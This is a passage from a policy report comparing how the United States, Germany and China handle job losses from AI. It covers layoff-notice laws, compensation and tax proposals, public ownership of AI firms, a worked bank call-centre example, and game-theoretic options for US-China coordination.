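In 2025, New York's labour department began requiring employers to disclose whether AI is behind a layoff. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that no employer has cited AI in a notice in the year since. Yet employers across the country blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total counted by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, and some of those jobs were probably in New York. Unlike a Chinese employer, a New York employer that names AI risks little more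 than bad publicity. An employment lawyer told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox." Connecticut's similar rule took effect in October 2026, so it is too early to judge its effect.

California passed SB 951 in September 2026. From July 2027, if AI or other automation wholly or substantially causes a mass layoff, the employer must list in its notice the job functions it will automate. The state will publish a summary every quarter. The 60-day notice period, the size of layoff that triggers a notice and the penalties stay the same, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026).

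The first drafts, collected in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), went much further. They would have required employers to give 90 days' notice, and those with more than 100 workers to give displaced staff the first chance at other positions. Employers would also have had to tell the state if they stopped hiring because of AI. By the time California State Assembly staff analysed the bill, the notice period was down to 60 days. The loss of the hiring clause matters most for young people. Bao Chunlei's point that a hiring freeze in China leaves no layoff notices applies equally to California.

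In Congress, senators of both parties have introduced bills to collect better data on how AI affects work. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would make major companies and federal agencies report AI-related job losses every quarter, according to *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2025). A later bill, the Workforce Transparency Act, would collect data on how people use AI at work, but only from organisations that volunteer it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support this bill, according to *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI's Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026). Anthropic's framework also calls for compulsory reporting by AI developers, including Anthropic.

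None of these measures would slow adoption. Anthropic would support rules on the pace of displacement once disruption reached the 10% tier, provided they bound every firm. Drawing on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, it argues that governments should steer a technology or stagger its adoption when they cannot fully compensate the people it hurts. Cai argues for steering on similar grounds. The State Council wants to act well before unemployment reaches 10%, but its guidelines don't bind private companies. At present, neither government can readily make a company slow down to protect jobs.

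Waiting for 10% unemployment is risky if companies respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer people. Unemployment could then stay moderate for years while many graduates take jobs below their qualifications. Anthropic partly addresses this by asking governments to also watch wages, underemployment and the labour share, but it gives no thresholds for them.

### Who pays

American proposals, like Liu Qingfeng's insurance and Ma Yide's extended benefits, face the problem of how a worker can prove that AI took the job. Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning want to copy Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers who lost jobs to imports. Their version would start at about 700 million dollars a year, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), a collection of other people's ideas that the company does not necessarily endorse. Divided among the 142,393 job cuts that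 employers blamed on AI, this would be about 4,900 dollars each. New York's experience suggests that employers' own statements would not be enough to decide who qualifies.

Will Raderman and Alex Mechanick therefore want Congress to improve help for all unemployed workers, however they lost their jobs, according to Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'*. A compromise is "livelihood insurance", which would pay out when a whole occupation changes. Once an official decided that translation was in decline, for example, translators could claim without proving why a particular contract ended. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, is designing a prototype with one of 14 grants described in OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The grants total 1 million dollars, or about 71,000 per project, plus credits for using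 OpenAI's models. Results are due in 2027.

Taxpayers would pay for most of this unless governments found new revenue. Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest studying a "token tax", which would work much like a sales tax on what AI produces for its users (a token is a small piece of text, and developers commonly charge by the token). If AI systems came to use a large share of the economy's resources, a tax on human customers would miss much of the economic activity, and the government might have to tax computing hardware instead.

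Token taxes would be easier to calculate than Jiang Xiaojuan's "substitution tax", which requires estimating how many people a company would have employed without AI, because developers already count tokens for billing. But a hospital that used AI to see more patients and a bank that used it to cut staff would both pay the tax. Brookings describes token taxes as one of several ideas that politicians and scholars are discussing, so they are further from becoming law than California's notices were a year ago.

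A less ambitious option is to end the tax advantage that machines have over people. Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, a research centre in Virginia, points out that American companies can immediately deduct the full cost of an AI system from their taxable income but face limits on deducting the cost of training workers. Removing those limits would make retraining cheaper without taxing AI, but would probably not change the decision of a company that saves as much as the bank with the call centre.

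### Who would own the gains

Americans have gone further than most Chinese writers in proposing that the public own part of the AI industry. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act in June 2026. The largest AI companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in shares, which would go into a public fund worth about $7 trillion, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A 5% annual payout would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions it thought harmful.

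The yearly payout equals what participants in the cash trial received each month, so it would supplement a wage rather than replace one. It would also shrink if share prices fell. The fund would own half of the shares and so bear half of any loss in their value, although Sanders's office argues that the companies would bear the losses. If the companies paid small dividends or none, the fund would have to sell shares to raise the 5%, gradually giving up its votes.

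Altman has suggested a much smaller stake. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that each leading AI company would give 5% of its equity to a US fund. OpenAI's talks with the Trump administration were at an early stage in July, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, gives OpenAI's valuation as $850 billion. At that valuation, a 5% stake would be worth $42.5 billion, or a one-time sum of about $125 per American. Stan adds that the Trump administration has already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but that no legal mechanism exists for giving citizens equity in AI companies.

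Only a small part of this agenda is already law. Under a 2025 act, the federal government puts 1,000 dollars into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At 5% a year, that would grow to about 2,400 dollars by the child's eighteenth birthday. Anthropic wants to extend the accounts to all working-age adults and allow AI companies' shares to fund them. It concedes that the accounts grow too slowly to help anyone who loses a job soon.

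China's government already owns many large companies, while Sanders would need Congress to take half of the AI companies' shares from their current owners. But Chinese citizens receive very little from state firms, so both China and the United States would need a rule that moves income from the owner of the shares to the public.

### The call centre in California and Germany

Suppose the bank that plans to replace 650 of its 1,000 call-centre staff is in California and pays the same wages, given here in yuan for comparison. It must give the workers and the state 60 days' notice, and from July 2027 the notice must also list the work that AI will take over. Keeping the 650 workers on for those two months costs about 8.5 million yuan, a sixth of what the bank will save in the first year. The bank owes no severance under state or federal law, doesn't have to offer other posts and doesn't need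 anyone's consent. If it skips the notice, workers can sue for up to 60 days' pay, which is roughly what keeping them on for the notice period would have cost.

The bank could also avoid giving notice by keeping each round of layoffs below the legal threshold. California's rule covers layoffs of 50 or more people at one site within 30 days, so a bank that dismissed 49 a month would finish in 14 months without giving notice. Federal law is easier to avoid at a site of this size. It applies when an employer dismisses 500 people, or at least a third of the staff, and it normally counts cuts within 90 days together. The bank could stay below that threshold by dismissing 320, then 220, then 110 people, with more than 90 days between rounds.

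In Germany, the bank must consult workers' representatives before collective redundancies, as a 1998 European Union directive requires of employers in every member state. German law goes further. If the staff have elected a works council, which is legally separate from the unions, the bank must inform it about the AI system while still planning it. The council can bring in an expert at the bank's expense. It also has a say over any software that can monitor employees, as most call-centre systems can, which gives it bargaining power.

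The bank must then negotiate with the council over whether, when and how to make the cuts. The council can't veto the cuts, but it can insist on a "social plan", a binding agreement on compensation. If the two sides fail to agree on the plan, a conciliation board with a neutral chair sets its terms. The bank must separately notify the employment agency. German courts have treated dismissals as void when the employer skipped the required consultation.

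This estimate assumes six months of talks, staff with an average of five years' service, and a social plan that pays half a month's to one month's wages per year of service. Wages during the talks would cost 25 million yuan, two months' notice 8.5 million, and compensation 11 to 21 million, for a total of roughly 44 to 55 million, or about a year of savings. In China, severance would cost 21 million for a lawful collective layoff and 42 million for unlawful dismissals. The German bank would probably still go ahead with the layoffs, but its workers would have eight months' warning.

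Many social plans also include a "transfer company", which employs displaced workers for up to a year while they train and look for work. The federal employment agency normally pays 60% of their lost net wages, or 67% if they have children. This is much closer to a real buffer period than anything the October 2026 guidelines require, because it has a fixed maximum length, a source of money and an agreement that workers can enforce. Its weakness is coverage, because most small German firms have no works council, and a new company that starts with AI and hires few people has nobody to consult.

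German judges also treat automation more leniently than the Beijing arbitrators did. They usually accept it as the employer's business decision and ask whether the post has really disappeared, whether the worker could fill another one after reasonable retraining, and whether the employer chose fairly among comparable staff. An employer can therefore lawfully dismiss a single worker because AI does the job. The Guangzhou judge's questions about retraining and vacancies are fairly close to the German approach.

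### Independent unions and courts

Unions outside government control can win protections that no legislature has enacted. American video-game performers struck over AI for almost eleven months in 2024 and 2025, and their new contract requires companies to get their consent before making digital copies of their voices or movements. The union can enforce that contract for all its members. China's voice actors have no such contract. Such protection is limited in the US, however, because only about one in ten workers belongs to a union, and few call centres or software companies have one.

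Unions also lobby. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) sponsored SB 951 and SB 947. SB 947 requires a person to check the evidence before an employer dismisses someone mainly on the output of an automated system. The state's Chamber of Commerce opposed both laws, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a similar bill in 2025 as too broad. In the bank's case, SB 947 would matter only if software picked the 650 people, because an employer may still give their work to AI. So a well-organised union movement in a sympathetic state obtained disclosure and human review, but not the 90 days or the right to another job.

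Independent courts help only where the law gives workers something to claim. A Californian laid off with proper notice has no case, even before an impartial judge. Liu and Zhou won in courts under Party leadership because Chinese law restricts dismissal. But an American or German union can sue the government or publish the cases it lost, and voters can remove the officials who wrote the rules. If Chinese officials decided that these rulings were slowing AI too much, they could stop publicising them and issue different guidance, and workers would have few ways to resist.

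### Is China protective and the West market-led?

The contrast holds best for a single worker whom AI replaces, who has a good claim in Beijing and usually none in Texas. It does not hold for large layoffs, which require 30 days' notice in China and 60 in the United States. It also does not describe Europe, where Denmark and Germany both differ from the United States at least as much as China does. Denmark lets employers dismiss people fairly easily but pays insured workers up to 90% of their old wage, below a cap, for as long as two years. Germany does more to protect the job itself.

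American unemployment benefits usually last no more than 26 weeks, while Chinese benefits can last up to 24 months. But roughly a quarter of unemployed Americans draw benefits, compared with 14.4% of unemployed people in China in 2023.

Scanlon argues that the Party's standing depends on rising living standards, which may leave it less able to tolerate disruptive AI adoption than many people in Washington think. They assume that China can spread AI without political constraints. The freeze on Wuhan's driverless taxis supports Scanlon's argument, but a few short episodes can't show that China is adopting AI more slowly overall. They do show that Chinese officials can act faster than a legislature when they want to, though the taxi drivers couldn't have claimed the freeze as a right.

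Chinese and Western proposals are similar on training and monitoring. China's June plan includes a skills programme for 1 million young people and about 1 million internships, according to the World Economic Forum's *Lessons from Chinese business leaders about integrating AI in the workplace*. Anthropic and OpenAI also want to fund training or research on it. Anthropic reads the evidence as showing that traditional government retraining has had mixed results, while short courses linked to particular employers and industries have raised incomes significantly. China could use that finding when it allocates its 50 million subsidised places, because the number of places filled does not show how many people found work.

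Officials in both countries also lack good data on AI's effect on jobs. Chinese companies have political reasons to keep layoffs quiet. American companies announce job cuts more openly, sometimes to impress investors, and may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Chinese figures therefore probably understate job losses from AI, while American announcements could overstate them.

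## What this means for international coordination

The case for coordinating on job loss depends on effects that cross borders, because a government can do most of what a displaced worker needs without involving other governments. It can raise unemployment benefit, tighten dismissal law or pay for retraining. If it does nothing, the harm falls mostly on its own citizens, whereas a country that neglects a pandemic soon harms its neighbours too.

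### How one country's choices affect another

A government may avoid protecting workers because it fears its companies will lose customers to companies in countries that adopt AI faster. Cai Fang's comparison with the Cold War arms race describes this fear well, but it treats the race to build AI and the race to adopt it as one. A country could lead the world in building AI models while its banks and insurers adopted them slowly. The two races are connected mainly because developers need paying customers. The fear is also better founded in some industries than in others. A car exporter that adopts AI slowly can lose sales abroad, but a hospital that does so has few foreign rivals.

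Exports can also displace workers in countries that had no say in the decision to automate. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2016 that competition from Chinese imports led to the loss of 2.0 to 2.4 million US jobs from 1999 to 2011. Cheap labour drove much of that competition, but cheap automated production could have the same effect. China also exports the machines themselves, and sold 11.3 billion yuan of robots to 148 countries and regions in the first quarter of 2026, according to a Chinese broker's figures reported by Huanqiu. Those sales are a small part of China's exports, and the figures do not show whether the buyers dismissed any workers.

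Services are similarly exposed. Nearly 2 million people in the Philippines work in call centres and other outsourced office jobs, mostly for foreign clients. If an American bank replaces its Manila call centre with AI, neither American notice law nor Chinese severance law helps the staff. The Philippine government has to support them, while the bank keeps the savings.

Profits can also leave the country where the jobs disappeared. Suppose a bank outside China has the same costs and tax rates as the bank in the earlier examples. It saves 51 million yuan a year in wages and pays 20 million of that to a foreign AI developer, half of which is the developer's profit. At a 25% tax rate, the bank's government collects 7.75 million yuan on the bank's extra profit of 31 million, but loses about 12.2 million in pension contributions on the wages. Another 2.5 million in tax on the developer's profit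 would cover part of the shortfall, but the developer can book that profit elsewhere, perhaps in a country that hardly taxes it.

There is a case for some coordination, but the form it should take depends on the problem. Tax rules could address tax avoidance, while the fear of falling behind would need a different measure, such as an agreement to adopt AI slowly.

### A race or a problem of trust?

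The fear of falling behind can be modelled as a game in which two countries each choose to adopt AI slowly or fast. The numbers below are invented. Each shows how well one country does on everything it cares about, including output, jobs and social peace.

| This country's choice | The other adopts slowly | The other adopts fast |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 1 |
| Fast, if a lone fast adopter gains a lot | 4 | 2 |
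| Fast, if the social cost falls mostly at home | 2.5 | 2 |

If a lone fast adopter gets 4, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by adopting fast whatever the other does, since it gets 4 rather than 3 if the other goes slowly, and 2 rather than 1 if the other adopts fast. Both therefore adopt fast and get 2, although both would get 3 by going slowly. A promise to go slowly is unreliable because each country gains by breaking it. A penalty of more than 1 for adopting fast would solve the problem, but somebody would have to impose it.

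Countries can also find it easier to keep an agreement when they face the same choice repeatedly. If one country breaks the agreement and the other responds by adopting AI fast permanently, the first gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. Keeping the agreement is then worthwhile for a country that values the next round at least 50% as much as the present one. If the other country needs two rounds to notice the breach, the threshold rises to about 71%, so agreements are easier to keep when countries can detect breaches quickly.

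If a lone fast adopter gets only 2.5, because unemployment and unrest at home cancel much of the gain, the problem is one of mutual assurance. A country that expects the other to go slowly does best by going slowly too, but if it expects the other to go fast, it does better by going fast, because 2 beats 1. With these numbers, a country should go slowly only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. No penalty is needed, and each government mainly has to convince the other that it will go slowly as promised.

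The two countries may face different payoffs. Suppose the United States would get 4 if it alone adopted fast, while China would get 2.5 if it alone did. The United States then adopts fast whatever China does, China expects this and also adopts fast, and both end up with 2. Reassurance would work only if it were enough to persuade both countries not to adopt fast.

The example also assumes that slow adoption by both is better than fast adoption by both, which optimists such as Qiu Chaoyi would dispute. If new jobs appear quickly and fast adoption by both is worth 3.5 to each, an agreement to slow down would make both poorer.

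### What evidence would tell the two apart

Whether countries face a prisoner's dilemma or a problem of mutual assurance depends mainly on how much a country gains by adopting AI quickly while others don't. Evidence for a prisoner's dilemma would include fast adopters taking export markets from slow ones, companies moving work to countries with weaker protections, and governments dropping those protections because of foreign competition. A government slowing adoption for domestic reasons and accepting some loss of exports would be evidence for mutual assurance.

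China's behaviour gives some support to mutual assurance. Scanlon notes that in a 2025 central bank survey, Chinese households' sentiment about employment was at a record low, so leaders have reason to take job losses at home seriously. The freeze on Wuhan's driverless taxis and the reported limits on Meituan's delivery vehicles show that officials sometimes act on that concern. But both cases are weak tests, because taxi rides and deliveries are local services and China gave up no export market by slowing down.

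An industry such as clothing, where Chinese factories compete with those in Vietnam and Bangladesh, would be a better test. If officials followed the October 2026 guidelines' call for caution in labour-intensive industries and held back automation in clothing exports while foreign rivals automated, that would be strong evidence for mutual assurance. If they quietly ignored the guidelines in clothing and slowed automation only in taxis and deliveries, the prisoner's dilemma would look more likely. The answer may well differ by industry, and if so, a single agreement for the whole economy would be badly designed.

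### China talks abroad about gaps between countries

China's international proposals on AI barely mention job loss. In the AI Plus opinions, the State Council's instruction to assess employment risks appears in the section on people's livelihoods at home. In the section on global cooperation, the State Council describes AI as an international public good and promises open-source technology, cooperation on computing power, data and talent, and help for developing countries. It also says that countries should jointly assess and respond to the risks of AI applications. Those could include risks to jobs, since the domestic section uses similar words for them, but the State Council does not say so.

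The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 13 points, on subjects from electricity use to technical standards. None deals with displaced workers, wages or unemployment insurance. The closest is a promise to improve public AI literacy and skills, with special attention to women and children. The plan also provides for sharing information about AI safety risks, and a government that wanted to could extend this to labour-market risks.

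A year later, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech on global governance (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He asked how to achieve "AI for all when the divide keeps widening", meaning the divide between countries, and warned against creating a new historical injustice. He noted that past technological revolutions had reshaped work, but he did not mention job losses. He had raised technology's effect on jobs and incomes in his 2021 speech on common prosperity.

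Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. Over roughly the same period, China plans 50 million subsidised training places at home, 10,000 times as many. The places for developing countries could help train officials and engineers, but they are far too few to retrain displaced workers.

China's planning agency, the NDRC, helps coordinate the country's response to job losses from AI, but two news summaries of the international AI cooperation plan it issued with other departments do not mention displacement. The plan was published on the day of Xi's speech. Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) lists data, computing power, talent, standards and ethics among the plan's eight areas. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) adds that the plan supports digital training in developing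 countries and takes the AI Plus initiative abroad.

Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, China's most ambitious proposal, in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later. The organization's stated aim is to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Work on employment would fit that aim, and many of the members have large numbers of young people looking for work.

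China says the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, but Caixin Global (2026) points out that the new organisation stands outside the UN system. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes it as an attempt to compete with the United States over global rules and to bring developing countries onto Chinese technology. She wants to see a broader membership before she believes it is gaining traction. Without the United States, the organisation could compare members' data and train their officials, but it could not settle a race between the two largest AI powers.

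China's emphasis is probably due in part to its audience. Governments without leading AI companies worry first about getting access to the technology, and a Chinese diplomat who dwelt on job losses would draw attention to the drawbacks of a Chinese export. China also objects to foreign comment on its labour law and may not want to invite any. These are inferences, but they fit the difference between what officials write at home and what they propose abroad.

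### Workers in the UN, BRICS, APEC and the G20

Workers' interests come up more often when labour ministers meet. In April 2025 the labour ministers of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, promised AI policies that would balance innovation with protecting workers. The promise created no fund or binding rule, but it shows that China can accept such language in an international text.

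China's main contribution at the UN has been a 2024 General Assembly resolution, adopted by consensus, on helping countries build their AI capacity. China also supports two newer UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue covers AI's social and economic effects, so governments could discuss employment there without creating another forum.

APEC, a group of Pacific economies, agreed on an AI initiative in 2025 that focuses on skills, adoption and infrastructure investment. China hosted the group's leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026. At talks there, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

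The most relevant recent text comes from the G20, which includes both China and the United States. In September, G20 ministers set nine voluntary aims in the *AI Prosperity Objectives* (2026). Most concern training, from school lessons to apprenticeships. The eighth encourages members to share information on how AI is changing occupations, and the ninth supports clear communication about the use of AI in the workplace. The objectives do not mention unemployment benefits, the labour share or how to pay for a difficult transition.

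Companies can sign an accompanying pledge, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026). Signatories promise to invest in training "on a voluntary basis", with no minimum amount, and concede only that AI "may contribute to evolving labor demands". A company could sign the pledge and still lay off its call centre staff soon afterwards.

Abroad, American and Chinese officials thus both treat the problem mainly as a shortage of skills and access. This makes it easy for them to agree on training, but it leaves out people who retrain and still find no job, the group that worries Cai most.

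### The state of US-China talks

The US and Chinese governments now talk about AI, mostly about security. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, but neither side's summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned their competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. They planned the next exchange for November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthrough but that analysts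 valued the new working groups.

When Xi met Trump again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called for coordination against AI's security risks, according to Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account does not mention that agreement, and neither account mentions jobs.

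Trade and technology disputes limit how far the talks can go. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the big disputes that remain. A Chinese official might reasonably suspect that an American proposal to adopt AI more slowly was another attempt to hold China back, and an American official could be equally suspicious of a Chinese proposal.

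The incident channel would help little with job losses, which build up over months and don't require an urgent call. The dialogue on risks and benefits is a better place for them. Officials could compare how they measure displacement without discussing chips or military secrets. The leaders' next chance to approve such work is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, though tariffs will also take up their time.

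### Six options, from easiest to hardest

The table ranks the main options by how likely China and the United States are to accept them in the next few years.

| Option | Cross-border problem it addresses | What exists already |
|---|---|---|
| Shared measurement | Governments guess how fast others are adopting AI | Common definitions of employment; the G20's aim of sharing information |
| Notice rules | Fear that protecting workers will cost business | National laws and a 1982 convention |
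| Labour standards | Competition through worse working conditions | Conventions and talks on platform work |
| Tax coordination | Profits that escape tax | A 15% minimum tax with a large exemption |
| Sharing windfall profits | Gains that collect in a few countries | Voluntary proposals |
| Joint pacing | A race to adopt | No agreement |

At present, no one can tell from the published numbers which country is losing more jobs to AI. A conference under the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, already sets the common definition of employment. It could add standard questions on whether an employer has handed tasks to AI, stopped hiring for a post or moved staff to other work. Better figures would also help show whether governments face a prisoner's dilemma or a lack of trust.

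The main objection is that a government that reports honestly may look worse than one that doesn't. China could withhold figures on AI, as it did with youth unemployment in 2023. The statisticians' conference also meets only about every five years, most recently in 2023. The two countries' statistical offices could start sooner by publishing data on vacancies and pay, as well as layoffs, for a few occupations such as translation and customer service.

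The ILO's 1982 convention on dismissal requires employers planning job cuts for technological reasons to inform workers' representatives in good time and notify the authorities. About 35 countries have ratified it, but neither China nor the United States has. Both countries already require notice of large layoffs, so adopting the American 60-day notice period as a common minimum would be a modest change.

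Requiring 60 days' notice would also do little damage to competitiveness. For the bank with the call centre, it costs a sixth of the first year's savings and nothing after that. This weakens the case for coordination, because a country can adopt such a rule without waiting for others. An international rule would mainly stop governments from using competitiveness as an excuse not to act. It would not help applicants who face a hiring freeze, or workers in another country whose employer loses a contract, unless governments extended it to them.

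**Labour standards.** In June 2025 the ILO's annual conference decided to draft a binding convention on platform work, with final negotiations due in June 2026. The issues under negotiation include pay, safety, social security and the automated systems that assign work and suspend accounts. Such rules would improve the work that many displaced people end up doing, though they would not stop AI from eliminating office jobs. They also matter outside China, because Chinese platforms such as Didi and Meituan now employ or contract drivers and couriers abroad.

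A convention binds only the countries that ratify it. China has ratified ILO conventions on employment policy, discrimination and forced labour, but not the two main ones on the right to organise and bargain collectively, which the United States has not ratified either. China's domestic rules already cover delivery times and work-injury insurance, so it could probably accept similar international standards. It would find a right to form independent unions much harder to accept. Employers also object that one standard cannot fit both a full-time courier and a student who drives three hours a week. That objection is fair for benefits but not for safety.

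In 2021 more than 130 countries, including China, agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax on their profits. Under this minimum, a country that taxes AI profits would lose less business to one that does not. In the bank example, the foreign developer would owe at least 1.5 million yuan on its profit of 10 million yuan, if it were large enough for the rule to apply.

But that money would usually go to the country where the developer booked the profit or had its headquarters, not to the country where 650 people had lost their jobs. A companion agreement that would give more of the tax to countries with many customers has stalled. In January 2026 governments exempted companies whose parent company is American from the main parts of the minimum tax that other countries could apply. Mainland China had not yet written the tax into its own law. Poorer countries may do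 better by taxing payments for foreign AI services directly, though they risk American tariffs in response. The token taxes and public shareholdings under discussion in the United States would not solve this problem, because they would raise money for Americans.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in *The Windfall Clause* (2020) that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. The best argument for this is that a company gives up little by promising before it knows whether it will win, whereas a winner would give up a great deal.

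Under the example schedule, a company pays nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, and much higher rates above that. World output is about 117 trillion dollars, so a company with profits of 500 billion dollars would pay about 3.8 billion dollars, or less than 50 cents for each person in the world. The schedule matters only if AI profits become enormous, and by then a government might forbid the company to send the money abroad.

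China prefers to share technology. Xi promised 30 countries the use of an AI weather-warning system, and Chinese developers let anyone download many of their models. Both can be valuable, but neither provides an income for someone in Manila who loses their job.

**Joint pacing of adoption** is the only option on the list that could directly stop a race to adopt. Cai offers a sensible target in a 2024 article: job destruction should stay in step with job creation, and AI should replace people no faster than they can retrain. Two governments could apply that target to particular occupations and slow adoption when displaced workers were taking too long to find jobs.

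Checking compliance would be extremely difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but AI adoption happens inside millions of companies, and a bank can replace staff with a software update. Neither government can easily make its private companies slow down, so neither could credibly promise the other that they would. China has AI adoption targets for 2027 and 2030, and Trump opposes global regulation of AI. Other countries would also have to join, or their exporters could take business from Chinese and American companies.

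Governments could monitor licensed services such as driverless taxis much more easily, because each vehicle needs a permit. But these services compete mainly with local drivers, so a country can slow their adoption on its own, as China briefly did in Wuhan. Foreign competition matters more in software, finance and manufacturing, where adoption is hardest to observe. A pacing agreement would require each government to trust the other's figures on adoption in these sectors, and neither government will have those figures until measurement improves.
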